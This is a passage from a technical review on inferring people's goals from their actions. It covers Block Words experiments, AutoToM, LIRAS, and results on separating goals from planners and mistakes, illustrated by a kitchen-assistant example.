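In the paper's example, the agent stacks "i" on top of "nk", and the proposer completes "ink" to "pink". The agent then stacks "t" on "p". An agent spelling "pink" would have to take the "t" off and put it down, which takes two more moves than putting it on the table in the first place. With β = 1, such an agent would be only about 0.14 (e⁻²) times as likely to stack the "t" on "p" as to put it on the table. "Pink" therefore loses most of its weight and soon drops out. On its own, the proposer would keep suggesting "pink", because adding "p" is still a good way to complete "ink".

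The candidates can therefore change after every action, and the algorithm never has to search the whole dictionary. Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler also generated new goals, but it drew them at random, regardless of the demonstration. Here the proposals depend on what the agent has just done, so a handful of them has a fair chance of including a plausible word. The algorithm also doesn't need a sign that a goal is missing, because it looks for new goals after every action, however well the present ones fit.

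### Sixteen scenarios

Each participant watched 8 of the 16 scenarios, and 50 people saw each one. The animation paused several times. At each pause, participants typed as many guesses as they liked and deleted any they no longer thought likely. If someone listed n words, the researchers gave each word a probability of 1/n.

The experiment had four conditions. In the simplest, the agent stacked its word more or less in order, so completing the partial word was enough to guess the goal. In the "irrational alternatives" condition, later moves ruled out some obvious completions, as with "pink". In the "garden path" condition, the first moves suggested one word but were preparation for another. The last condition used longer or less common words: "aft", "chump", "wizard" and "banish".

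Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 175 of the 800 responses (22%). In 36 of these, the participant never changed their guesses, and in 139 they added guesses but never removed any. The researchers regarded this as failing to follow the instructions. They may be right, but an observer who can't give up a wrong guess would respond the same way. Since the model regularly drops guesses, the exclusions may also have made people look more like the model.

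### People, exact inference and guessing alone

The researchers compared the algorithm with two alternatives. Exact inference scored every possible word from the start, and the proposer alone guessed words without checking them against the agent's plan. The measure of similarity to human guesses was intersection over union:

similarity = sum of the smaller probability for each word ÷ sum of the larger probability for each word

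Identical distributions score 1, and distributions that share half their probability score 0.33. The open-ended search scored 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposals alone. It matched people's guesses most closely when N was 2. These differences are small, and the researchers had tuned the models' settings to the same human guesses. Two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other, so even the best model did not capture everything their guesses had in common.

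The irrational alternatives give the clearest sign that people check their guesses against a plan. There, the open-ended search scored 0.36 to 0.39, while proposals alone scored 0.33 to 0.34. In one scenario, the agent was spelling "stake" and at one point stacked "m" on "f", which makes little sense for "make" or "fake". Participants, exact inference and the open-ended search all favoured "take", while proposals alone still favoured "make".

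Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured accuracy, the average probability that people or models gave to the true word. The ranges in the table cover values of N from 2 to 50.

| Condition | People | Exact inference | Open-ended search | Proposals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked in order | 0.137 | 0.157 | 0.164–0.193 | 0.131–0.146 |
| Irrational alternatives | 0.179 | 0.194 | 0.169–0.234 | 0.134–0.159 |
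| Garden paths | about 0.11 | about 0.11 | 0.124–0.148 | 0.138–0.152 |
| Uncommon words | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.123–0.172 | 0.101–0.117 |
| All scenarios | 0.139 | 0.153 | 0.153–0.183 | 0.132–0.141 |

An approximation can score higher than exact inference partly because this measure can reward overconfidence. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, an observer who reports those numbers has an average accuracy of 0.52, while one who puts 100% on the first word averages 0.60. The open-ended search committed early to words that completed the first few letters, while exact inference stayed much more uncertain. The more uncertain answer may be more useful to an assistant that has to decide whether to act.

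The open-ended search is much faster than exact inference. On a laptop, exact inference took 7.3 seconds per action, while the search took 0.08 seconds with N = 2. In *Research Statement*, Zhi-Xuan (2024) presents the method as a way to scale up AI assistance, citing this speed and an accuracy that matches exact inference over as many as 800 goals. But the accuracy is an average over many runs, and an assistant would have only one run to go on. With N = 2, the standard deviation was 0.218, larger than the average itself (0.177 in the speed test). With N = 20, the standard deviation fell to 0.069, and the search still took less than half a second per action.

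### When the right word doesn't come to mind

The scenarios with uncommon words show most directly what happens when an observer's guesses don't include the right goal. In the "chump" scenario, the agent's moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most participants didn't list "chump" until the last action, and the open-ended search with N = 2 also largely missed it. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability two actions earlier, even though its prior was lower than those of the more common alternatives.

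As with cat-feeding in the kitchen, giving a goal a low prior hurts inference less than leaving it out of the candidates. Increasing the number of proposals, N, from 2 to 20 raised accuracy across the four uncommon words from 0.123 to 0.172.

Garden paths caused the opposite problem, because participants thought of the wrong word first and kept considering it. In one scenario, the agent was spelling "mother", but its first moves suggested "atom" and "custom". Participants still gave these words a lot of weight after the agent's moves no longer suggested them. The proposer alone was more accurate than people here because it stores no earlier guesses. It did worse than people in the irrational alternatives, where earlier moves held useful evidence.

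Larger values of N helped the search avoid getting stuck by adding more new words at every step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may instead vary when they look for new guesses. If people start looking when their current guesses stop making sense, they have a signal similar to the robot arm's low β, but the experiment didn't test this.

The payment scheme makes the human data harder to interpret. At each pause, a participant who listed n guesses earned 10/n cents if one of them was correct. Suppose a participant thinks the word is "jump" with a probability of 50%, "hump" with 30% and "chump" with 20%. Listing only "jump" earns 5 cents on average, while listing all three earns 3.3 cents. A participant who had thought of "chump" could therefore have left it out to earn more. The interface also accepted only strings of available letters, so participants could not report that none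 of their guesses seemed right.

### Words the proposer never reaches

Suppose each proposal has a 0.1% chance of being the true word at every step. The chance that the word comes up at least once in six steps is then about 1% with N = 2 and 26% with N = 50. If the probability is zero, the word stays missing however long the algorithm runs.

Scoring can partly make up for a weak proposer. A cruder proposer that completed a random tower had an accuracy of about 0.07 by itself. With the plan-based scoring, accuracy was 0.115 for N = 2 and about 0.16 for N = 5 or more.

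Extra proposals didn't make up for poor estimates of how likely each word was. When the model used word frequencies from ordinary text, its similarity to human guesses stayed near 0.20 for every value of N. It reached about 0.34 after the researchers flattened the frequencies, so that a word 10,000 times as common as another counted as only about ten times as probable. People playing a word game evidently expect unusual words more often than they meet them in text. Similarly, an assistant that learned from what most people do in kitchens might seldom propose an unusual goal, even when the person it is helping has that goal.

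The algorithm doesn't detect when all the current words fit badly. Like normalisation in the kitchen, resampling only compares the candidates with each other, so the algorithm would still return a list of words if the agent were just tidying the blocks away. The algorithm is a type of particle filter, and the weights in a particle filter can also provide an estimate of the model evidence. A designer could compare that estimate with a random chooser's, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't include such a check. The check wouldn't always help, because an agent spelling "chump" in order builds "ump" and then "hump", exactly as if "hump" were the goal, so there is no misfit until the last block.

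The algorithm can find only goals that are English words, so each goal it finds is a missing value. If the agent also cared about the colours of the blocks, the algorithm could not propose that goal. Davidson and colleagues (2025) note that earlier models of goal inference, including those of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, dealt with objectives such as reaching one specific state of the world, which are much simpler than people's goals. In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents goals as open-ended computer programs, which can include the order of subgoals and continuous constraints.

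The participants had the same restriction. They knew the goal was a word, and they probably already knew the word "chump". According to *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026), people who reason about someone else's mental states generally search only among goals they already know. Block Words is consistent with this claim but can't test it, because no scenario required a new kind of goal. The researchers also chose the words and designed the moves, so participants weren't inferring a real person's goal.

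Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that the Block Words method relies on actions alone. Their cooking robot also listens to what the person says, gets its candidate goals from a language model, and asks a question when:

entropy over the current goals > cost of interrupting × ln(number of goals)

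The highest possible entropy is ln(number of goals), and the robot asks only when its entropy, as a fraction of that maximum, exceeds the interruption cost. After five cat-feeding actions in the two-goal kitchen, the entropy is about 20% of the maximum. If the language model hadn't suggested feeding the cat as a goal by then, a robot with an interruption cost of 0.3 would fetch the tea without asking.

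## A language-model system that adds mental variables

The proposer in Block Words could only complete English words, whereas a language model can describe almost any goal. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines goals proposed by a language model with a search that changes the structure of its model of the person. It answers questions about what people in a story or video believe or want. It may start with a model that covers only what a character sees and believes, then add the character's goal or go back to earlier events.

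### How AutoToM builds a model of a person

The language model first reads the question and its answer options to identify which mental variable the question is about. It then picks the variables that seem necessary from a short list: the state of the world and the person's observations, beliefs, actions and goal. For each hidden variable, it writes several hypotheses as sentences, such as "she wants to make tea".

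AutoToM also uses the language model to estimate local probabilities, such as the probability of an action given a goal and a belief. It prompts the model to rate a statement as likely or unlikely. In the kitchen example, the prompt might include the person's goal of making tea, and the model would rate whether she is likely to get out cat food. AutoToM then uses Bayes' rule to combine the ratings into a probability for each answer option.

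Expressing goals as sentences makes missing features less of an obstacle. The robot arm needed a variable for the cup's distance to the laptop before it could represent a wish to keep the cup away from the laptop. A language model can put that wish into words and judge which actions would fit it. But the description it works from has to mention the relevant things. The prompt for beliefs includes an instruction to list the entities in the given information and build hypotheses from those. The prompt for goals requires hypotheses that match the given information "perfectly". If the description of the kitchen mentions the cat's bowl only as "a bowl", the language model is unlikely to propose a goal that involves a cat.

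AutoToM's search can add mental variables only from a fixed list: a goal, a belief, an observation or, when people reason about each other, a belief about someone else's mind. Together with the choice between actions and speech, these options allow 30 structures per time step. AutoToM can't add a new kind of variable, such as a habit or a mood. Adding a goal variable lets the model consider goals, but it can infer the right goal only if the language model includes that goal among the hypotheses it writes.

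### A search that rewards confidence

The search scores each model by its utility for the question:

utility = −H(answer | observations) − α × number of hidden variables

H is the entropy of the answer's probabilities, so a confident answer scores higher. Here α is the penalty for each hidden variable, not a concentration parameter, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.02.

In one example, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her knowledge, and she then arranges them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh or damaged. The first model contained the state of the roses, her observation and her belief, and gave each answer a probability of 50%. The entropy was 0.693 and the penalty for the two hidden variables was 0.04, so the utility was −0.733. The system then added her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. This raised the probability that she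 believes the roses are fresh to 97% and the utility to −0.195.

The published algorithm starts with the latest time step, tries each unused variable and keeps the one that raises the utility most. When no variable raises it further, the algorithm compares the utility with a threshold of −0.693. If the utility is lower, it adds the previous time step and repeats; otherwise it stops. In a video with 23 time steps, a man who wants salmon looks in several cupboards and is about to open the microwave. The last step alone gave a 99.8% probability that he thinks the salmon is in the microwave, so the search ended without examining the other 22.

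For a question with two answers, this threshold is easy to reach. A 50:50 split between the answers has an entropy of 0.693, so the penalty for even one variable puts the utility below the threshold. But with one hidden variable, the search can stop once one answer has a probability slightly above 60%.

### Confidence and fit in the kitchen

The utility depends on the observations only through the normalised probabilities of the answers. As in the two-goal kitchen, these probabilities don't reflect how badly all the listed goals fit the observations. The search therefore responds to uncertainty about the answer but not to a poor fit, however good the language model's judgements are.

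Suppose AutoToM had to choose between tea and coffee using the earlier kitchen probabilities, and treated the five cat-feeding actions as a single time step. Tea would have a probability of 97%, and with the goal as the only hidden variable, the utility would be −0.156. Another variable could raise the utility by at most 0.116, and only by making one of the two wrong answers more than 97.5% probable. If AutoToM instead took the actions one at a time, starting with the latest, it could stop after one, because the utility would be −0.657, which is above the threshold. Tea would then be 67% probable.

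The same rule would reject the variable that helped the robot arm. An assistant that is unsure whether β is 0 or 1 gives tea a probability of about 50% after the five actions. Its utility would be −0.733, far below the −0.156 of the assistant that is sure of tea. The variable lets the assistant detect that neither goal explains the person's behaviour, but the search would penalise the resulting doubt.

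Model evidence can lead to a different decision. The table compares the list of tea and coffee with the same list plus cat-feeding, at a prior of 1%. It omits the complexity penalty, which is the same for both models because each has one hidden variable.

| Actions seen | Negative entropy, two goals | Negative entropy, three goals | Evidence for three goals ÷ evidence for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.64 | −0.85 | 1.07 |
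| 2 | −0.50 | −0.97 | 1.6 |
| 3 | −0.35 | −0.58 | 4.8 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.17 | 25 |
| 5 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 152 |

The evidence favours the longer list from the first action, if only slightly. The entropy criterion favours the shorter list until the fourth action, because a plausible third goal makes the answer less certain. By the time the criterion favours the longer list, cat-feeding already has a probability of 96%. A system that chose its goals by confidence would therefore leave out the right one while there was still time to leave the kettle off. AutoToM uses the criterion to choose variables and time steps rather than lists of goals, so the table illustrates the objective and doesn't predict what AutoToM would do in a kitchen.

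Zhang and colleagues couldn't simply replace entropy with model evidence. To calculate the evidence, the probabilities of all possible actions under each goal must sum to one. A language model that judges one statement at a time might rate every action as likely under a vague goal, such as "she wants to do something in the kitchen", and that goal would then seem to explain everything. A simpler way to detect a missing goal would be to check whether the language model rates the observed action as unlikely under every goal. AutoToM discards hypotheses with very low local probabilities, but it does this to save computation.

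### Questions that list the right answer

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five benchmarks of questions about people's mental states. They ran it with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and compared it with GPT-4o alone and with reasoning models from around the same time. They also tested versions of AutoToM with parts of the search removed. One of these used a fixed structure, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with an observation, a belief and a goal.

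| System (% correct) | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | 88.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4o alone | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 49.7 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 69.1 |
| o3-mini-high | 73.1 | 86.9 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 78.0 | 82.8 | 54.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
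| AutoToM, no added variables | 85.8 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 66.5 | 77.5 |
| AutoToM, fixed POMDP | 76.0 | 86.5 | 82.7 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 72.6 |
| AutoToM, last time step only | 68.4 | 77.8 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 44.5 | 69.1 |
| AutoToM, all time steps | 86.0 | 79.1 | 76.2 | 79.3 | 69.0 | 77.9 |

The full AutoToM system scored 19 points higher on average than GPT-4o alone. It beat the best reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, by about 8 points, but much of that lead came from MMToM-QA. On the other four benchmarks, AutoToM averaged 82.3% and Gemini 79.2%. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so the results are better evidence of what the method added to GPT-4o than of how AutoToM would rank today.

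Adding variables raised the average score by about 5 points, and by almost 9 on BigToM. Letting AutoToM stop early, instead of making it use every time step, also raised its score and reduced its token use from about 19,000 to 10,000 per question. On these benchmarks, confidence was a useful guide to which variables and events mattered.

The questions come with answer options that include the correct one, and AutoToM uses the differences between the options to decide what to infer. If its model of the person can't distinguish between the options, the model probably lacks something relevant, so uncertainty is a reasonable signal to expand it. Even with the true goal among the options, AutoToM did worse on questions about goals than on questions about beliefs. It answered 69.3% of the goal questions in MMToM-QA correctly, compared with 96.7% of the belief questions. In MuMA-ToM, the figures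 were 77.0% and 88.3%.

A demonstration of the system's debugging tool shows how relying on confidence can lead to a wrong answer. In the story, an apprentice takes the peanut butter out of a chef's soup and puts in tomato paste. AutoToM assumed that the chef had seen the tomato paste and inferred that he very probably believed it was in the soup. It reached the right answer only after a person pointed out that the story doesn't specify what he saw, and that his goal should mention peanut butter. This is only one example, but the utility can't detect this kind of error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search sometimes overlooks a relevant mental variable. They don't report a more direct test, which would remove the correct option from each question and check whether AutoToM's confidence fell.

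They also compared AutoToM's probabilities with human judgements from earlier studies, in which people watched a figure move around a grid. For goals, AutoToM's correlation with human judgements was 0.93, slightly below o3-mini-high's 0.97. In a harder task, where the figure couldn't see every food truck on a campus, AutoToM's correlations were 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, while o3-mini-high's were 0.52 and 0.03. The comparison covered only six scenarios for goals and seven for food trucks, and in both tasks the possible answers were known in advance.

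### Proposing goals while someone works

In a further experiment, AutoToM had to help another agent with simulated housework, without any answer options to choose from. It kept up to 20 possible goals. After each action, the language model proposed new goals to fill any empty places, and the system reweighted all the goals by how well they explained that action. It then normalised the weights and dropped every goal with a weight below 10%.

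As in Block Words, new goals could therefore appear after every action, even when there was no sign that a goal was missing. But the cutoff may remove a good candidate too soon. In the three-goal kitchen, cat-feeding has a probability of only 7.5% after the first action, so the cutoff would remove it. It could return if the language model proposed it again, which is plausible if the person's next action also involves cat food.

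AutoToM's help gave the agent a speedup of 27.7%, or about 22% fewer steps. The speedup was 6.8% when GPT-4o proposed the goals without the Bayesian weighting, and 6.3% with help toward a randomly chosen goal. The experiment ran each of 20 episodes three times. The systems were given the four possible kinds of task: setting the table, preparing food, putting things in the fridge, and putting things in the dishwasher. They had to infer details such as which objects the agent wanted and how many, but no episode involved a goal outside those four categories.

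### Writing the whole model from a description

AutoToM relies on a language model throughout the inference. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, which uses a language model to write a model of the agent and a conventional program to do the inference. LIRAS turns a written description into code that defines the objects in a scene, what each action does, which goals the agent may have, and what it can see. A model that handles images and text converts each video frame into the same terms. A planner then estimates how useful each action would be for each possible goal or belief, and the Boltzmann rule turns these estimates into probabilities.

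These probabilities sum to one over the possible actions, unlike separate judgements of "likely" or "unlikely". They could therefore be used to calculate model evidence and compare LIRAS with a random chooser. But LIRAS only checks that the code is valid and runs, so a program that omits the person's real goal can pass. Ying and colleagues sampled programs until one ran to completion and used it for the inference.

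Descriptions can still fill gaps that would be hard to detect from behaviour alone. In one set of tests, a player collects keys to reach a gem in a maze. Normally a key opens one door of its own colour, but in other versions a door needs two keys, a key opens every door of its colour, or a key opens a door of a different colour. Each video in the altered versions is identical to one shown under the normal rules, so only the written instructions differ. In the kitchen, a sentence such as "she has just adopted a cat" could add cat-feeding to the list of possible goals before her first action.

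Ying and colleagues collected judgements from 100 people, 20 for each of five versions of the maze task, and excluded 13 who rated every option as highly likely. They also used published judgements about the food trucks and about an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain. LIRAS, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched human judgements more closely than GPT-4o, o3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash prompted to reason step by step. Gemini's answers were sometimes negatively correlated with people's. The language model also did significantly worse than Bayesian inference when it was given the finished code and asked for the answer directly, so the improvement didn't come from the code alone.

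Agreement with people is a limited test here, because the participants and the system were both given the gems the player might want. If the real goal had been something else, such as exploring the maze, both could have made the same mistake. The study also doesn't settle whether LIRAS is better than AutoToM, because AutoToM accepts only text, and the video descriptions that Ying and colleagues had other models write for it were often wrong or incomplete.

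### Using prediction errors to propose new models

Two systems from 2026 use language models to propose scientific hypotheses and check them against data. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, a language model suggests mathematical forms for the relation between an experiment's settings and its results. The system evaluates these suggestions with Bayesian inference, chooses further experiments, and revises its hypotheses. It doesn't search over the form of the random noise, which is fixed for each task.

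*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses residuals, the differences between predictions and observations, to guide the language model's search for new mechanisms. It scores candidates with the Bayesian information criterion, an approximation to model evidence that penalises extra parameters. Across 57 simulated worlds, this approach worked much better than choosing from nine fixed mechanisms. But the language model also supplied the initial hypotheses, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adding mechanisms later.

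With a similar method, a kitchen assistant could expand its list of goals when no listed goal explains an action well, which is a better reason than being unsure between tea and coffee. Handling cat food is improbable under both goals, so the assistant could ask a language model which goals would explain it, then score the new goals on the whole record of actions. Neither paper tests this on people. An assistant also has less freedom to experiment than a scientist with a simulated world, because it can't make someone repeat their morning under different conditions.

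## Telling a missing goal from a mistake or a false belief

When someone who usually makes tea picks up a tin of cat food, she may have a goal that the assistant's list omits. Or she may believe the tin holds tea, or have picked it up by accident. She may also have planned badly and left the tea where she can't reach it without moving the cat food first. Adding a goal to the list helps only in the first case. In the others, the assistant would attribute to her a goal she doesn't have.

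Repetition can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose there is initially a 1% chance that she wants to feed the cat, and a 2% chance that she wants tea and has mistaken the tin for the tea caddy. In both cases, each of her actions has a 60% chance of involving the tin, compared with 10% if she is making tea and handles it only by accident. Five such actions are therefore about 7,800 times as probable under the missing goal or the false belief as they are if she handles the tin only by accident. But the false belief stays twice as probable as the missing goal however often she handles the tin, because both make her actions equally probable.

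### Goals and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores every action in every state. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which gives an action for each state. Biases, false beliefs and poor planning belong to the planner. To rule out a lack of data as the cause, they assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy and only has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) equals that policy.

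Every reward function R passes this test, because there is always a planner that ignores R and returns the observed policy. The space of reward functions here is complete, so the difficulty remains even when no goal is missing from the list. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

Regret is the value a policy loses compared with the best policy for a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret for some reward function is at least half of the worst regret possible. Every reward function fits the person's behaviour, so the assistant can't rule out that this one is the person's.

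### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They give three pairs that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward function | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns the observed policy | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and acts mechanically |
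| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |

All three pairs in the table are nearly as short as the shortest pair that fits. Given any pair that fits, a program can run the planner on the reward function to get the policy, then turn that policy into any of the three with a few more lines. Reversing a pair is just as easy. A planner that maximises R chooses the same actions as one that minimises −R, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite.

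The argument also works only if the sensible explanation of a person is longer than these, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible explanation must contain a great deal of detail about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also argue that we can't infer all this detail from behaviour, because people disagree about what counts as a bias. But human behaviour is complicated too, and a long explanation could be the shortest one that produces it. In that case, the reversed pair would be longer than the sensible explanation by the code for two changes of sign. If the prior probability halves with every extra bit, ten extra bits would make the reversed pair about 1,000 times less probable. The number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and nobody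 has settled which languages are reasonable.

The first theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it matters more for an assistant than for someone who only wants to predict behaviour. Prediction doesn't require separating the goal from the planner, but to help, an assistant has to decide which parts of a person's behaviour to support and which to correct.

### Assumptions about people

People constantly judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a system could learn if it started with a few of these assumptions, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that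 the system knows the person's rewards for some of the tasks.

They simulated twelve demonstrators on 14×14 grids. One was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, one was underconfident about this, and two were prone to temptation in different ways. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network learned the planner, and the system then inferred a reward function from each policy. The table shows the reward an optimal planner would earn by using the inferred function, as a percentage of the maximum.

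| Method | Mean of all twelve | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network trained on the Boltzmann rule | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from optimal planning | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| The same, without that starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
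| Exact calculation instead of a network, assuming optimal planning | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

The fifth row agrees with the theorem. Without the assumption that people are nearly optimal, the system learned almost nothing useful from 8,000 policies. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is small compared with the loss from approximating it with a network. That is true when the exact calculation uses the right assumption about the demonstrator, as it did for the optimal demonstrator, where it scored 98.1%. With noisy demonstrators, the assumption was wrong, and the exact calculation did worse on average than learning the planner.

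The system needed known rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 policies, which is a demanding requirement. Assuming a constant planner is also a strong assumption, because Shah and colleagues say people probably have different biases in different tasks. Every demonstrator was a program whose reward the system could represent, so no goal was ever missing.

### Evidence beyond the behaviour

A system can also skip the planner and learn from examples of what people did when their goals were known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards from behaviour, including both gestures and clumsy attempts at a task. The network did almost as well as possible on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues. The paper proves that with enough data the method matches the best possible inference, provided the behaviour comes from the same distribution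 in training and in use. A missing goal can easily break this condition. If nobody in the training data fed a cat, nothing in that data would teach the network to connect the tin with one.

The alternative is to rely on a slightly wrong behaviour model, which can lead to serious mistakes. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that when actions vary continuously, even tiny errors in the model can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. They also cite a result that if the best action isn't the one the person takes most often, assuming the person follows the Boltzmann rule can lead to the wrong optimal policies even with unlimited data.

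Economists face a similar problem when they infer preferences from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of people who read serial fiction online. A reader can always stop, and the researchers set the value of stopping to zero. This lets them separate how much a reader enjoys the present episode from how much the reader looks forward to later ones. The method still assumes that readers choose rationally given what they expect.

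In the survey's economic models, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because they know things that the researcher doesn't. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning treats the randomness as error. For a single choice, both interpretations give the Boltzmann formula, so a 10% chance that someone making tea handles cat food may reflect either slips or reasons missing from the model. This is also why the robot arm's low β is only a sign that something is wrong.

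A simple way to remove some of the ambiguity between goals and rationality is to fix the size of the rewards. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) do this in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, as Bobu and colleagues did for their robot arm, so that they can estimate the unknown rationality parameter of players in competitive games. This method recovers how consistent a player is if the choice rule is right, but it doesn't test the rule.

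### Agents that are rational by construction

Active inference seems to avoid the problem by assuming that every agent plans the same way, choosing actions by minimising expected free energy. *Active Inference* concludes that "rationality is guaranteed given the agent's generative model".

For an observer, however, the ambiguity only moves into the agent's beliefs and preferences. Suppose the person reaches for the left of two tins on the shelf. She may want tea and be 90% sure the left tin holds it, or she may want cat food and be 90% sure the left tin holds that. In both cases, her preference distribution gives 0.80 to what she wants and 0.20 to the other thing. Leaving out information gain, reaching for the left tin has an expected free energy of 0.36 under either explanation, and reaching for the right one has 1.47. Both explanations therefore give the left tin a probability of 75%, and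 watching her reach for it any number of times can't show which is correct.

The second pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's table is an extreme case that combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing whatever the person does. An active-inference observer could also account for any behaviour by giving the person a preference for exactly the outcomes that followed. So the claim of guaranteed rationality is a rule for describing an agent, and no behaviour could refute it. *Active Inference* adds that an observer can inspect the beliefs and preferences in an agent's model to see why it acted. That works for an artificial agent whose variables are visible, but a household assistant can't directly inspect the beliefs and preferences of the person in the kitchen.

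An assistant needs outside evidence about a person's beliefs, just as it does about their planner. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much behaviour can reveal about an agent's model of the world, and which actions remain possible given what behaviour can't reveal. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person who gives feedback on an AI system without seeing everything it does. Knowing how the person forms beliefs removes the ambiguity in their feedback if every difference in reward that leaves the feedback unchanged also leaves the true value of the AI's behaviour unchanged. An assistant would have to know the person's beliefs in some detail to check this.

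### Mistakes that observers can allow for

Observers can allow for some kinds of error if they make reasonable assumptions. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* describes an agent that can go wrong in three ways. It can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word it wants to build. It can fail to plan far enough ahead because it searches only a limited number of steps before acting. And it can carry out an action it didn't intend. An observer who knows this model allows for all three errors when inferring the goal.

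Alanqary, Lin and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's in two experiments. In the first, an agent moved through a maze to collect one of three gems, some behind locked doors, and each key opened only one door. The researchers analysed the guesses of 18 people who watched 16 sequences of moves. The second experiment used Block Words with a list of five possible words, and 27 people each watched 10 of 16 sequences. Some sequences contained no mistakes, and the others made one kind of mistake especially likely.

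In one maze, the agent used its only key on the first of two doors that blocked the red gem, without collecting the keys it would need later. People recognised that its goal was the red gem as soon as it opened the door, although it could no longer reach that gem. The full model made the same inference. A Boltzmann model, which assumes that the agent has considered every future state, shifted probability towards the yellow gem because that was the only gem the agent could reach without a key. In a Block Words sequence, the agent stacked "paer". People and the full model inferred "pear", while the Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", which took fewer moves to complete.

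Over all sequences, the full model's guesses correlated with people's average guesses at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in Block Words, higher than any simpler model's. The researchers also removed one kind of mistake at a time from the model. In the maze, models that allowed only for unintended actions did slightly better than the full model on sequences with that kind of mistake, but much worse when the agent had planned badly. In Block Words, the Boltzmann model did well on sequences with short-sighted plans. The researchers suggest that these errors looked like slips because they took only one or two moves to undo. A planning error may have to last a while before an observer can tell it from a slip.

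People could infer the goal well without identifying the error. When asked about the last two sequences, 81% of participants noticed a mistake in the maze and 70% in Block Words, but they correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time. An assistant might likewise help with the right goal while misunderstanding what went wrong.

Neither experiment included a goal outside the list. Participants could answer "I don't know", but the researchers counted this as equal confidence in every listed goal. A participant who suspected an unlisted word had no way to report it.

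Allowing for mistakes can make a missing goal harder to notice. Suppose the list of goals contains "pear" but not "pare", and the agent builds "pare" because it wants that word. The full model can treat this as a misspelling of "pear". In the best-fitting version for Block Words, the agent has a 20% chance of correcting a confused goal at each step, so a slip has an 11% chance of lasting ten further steps and a 1% chance of lasting twenty. The longer the agent leaves "pare" standing, the less plausible a slip becomes, but the model has no better explanation on its list.

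### Updating when the truth is excluded

An assistant that keeps updating among the listed goals will usually become more certain as it gets more data. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), Robert Berk proved that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the process that produced the data. The closest hypotheses are those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the true process does.

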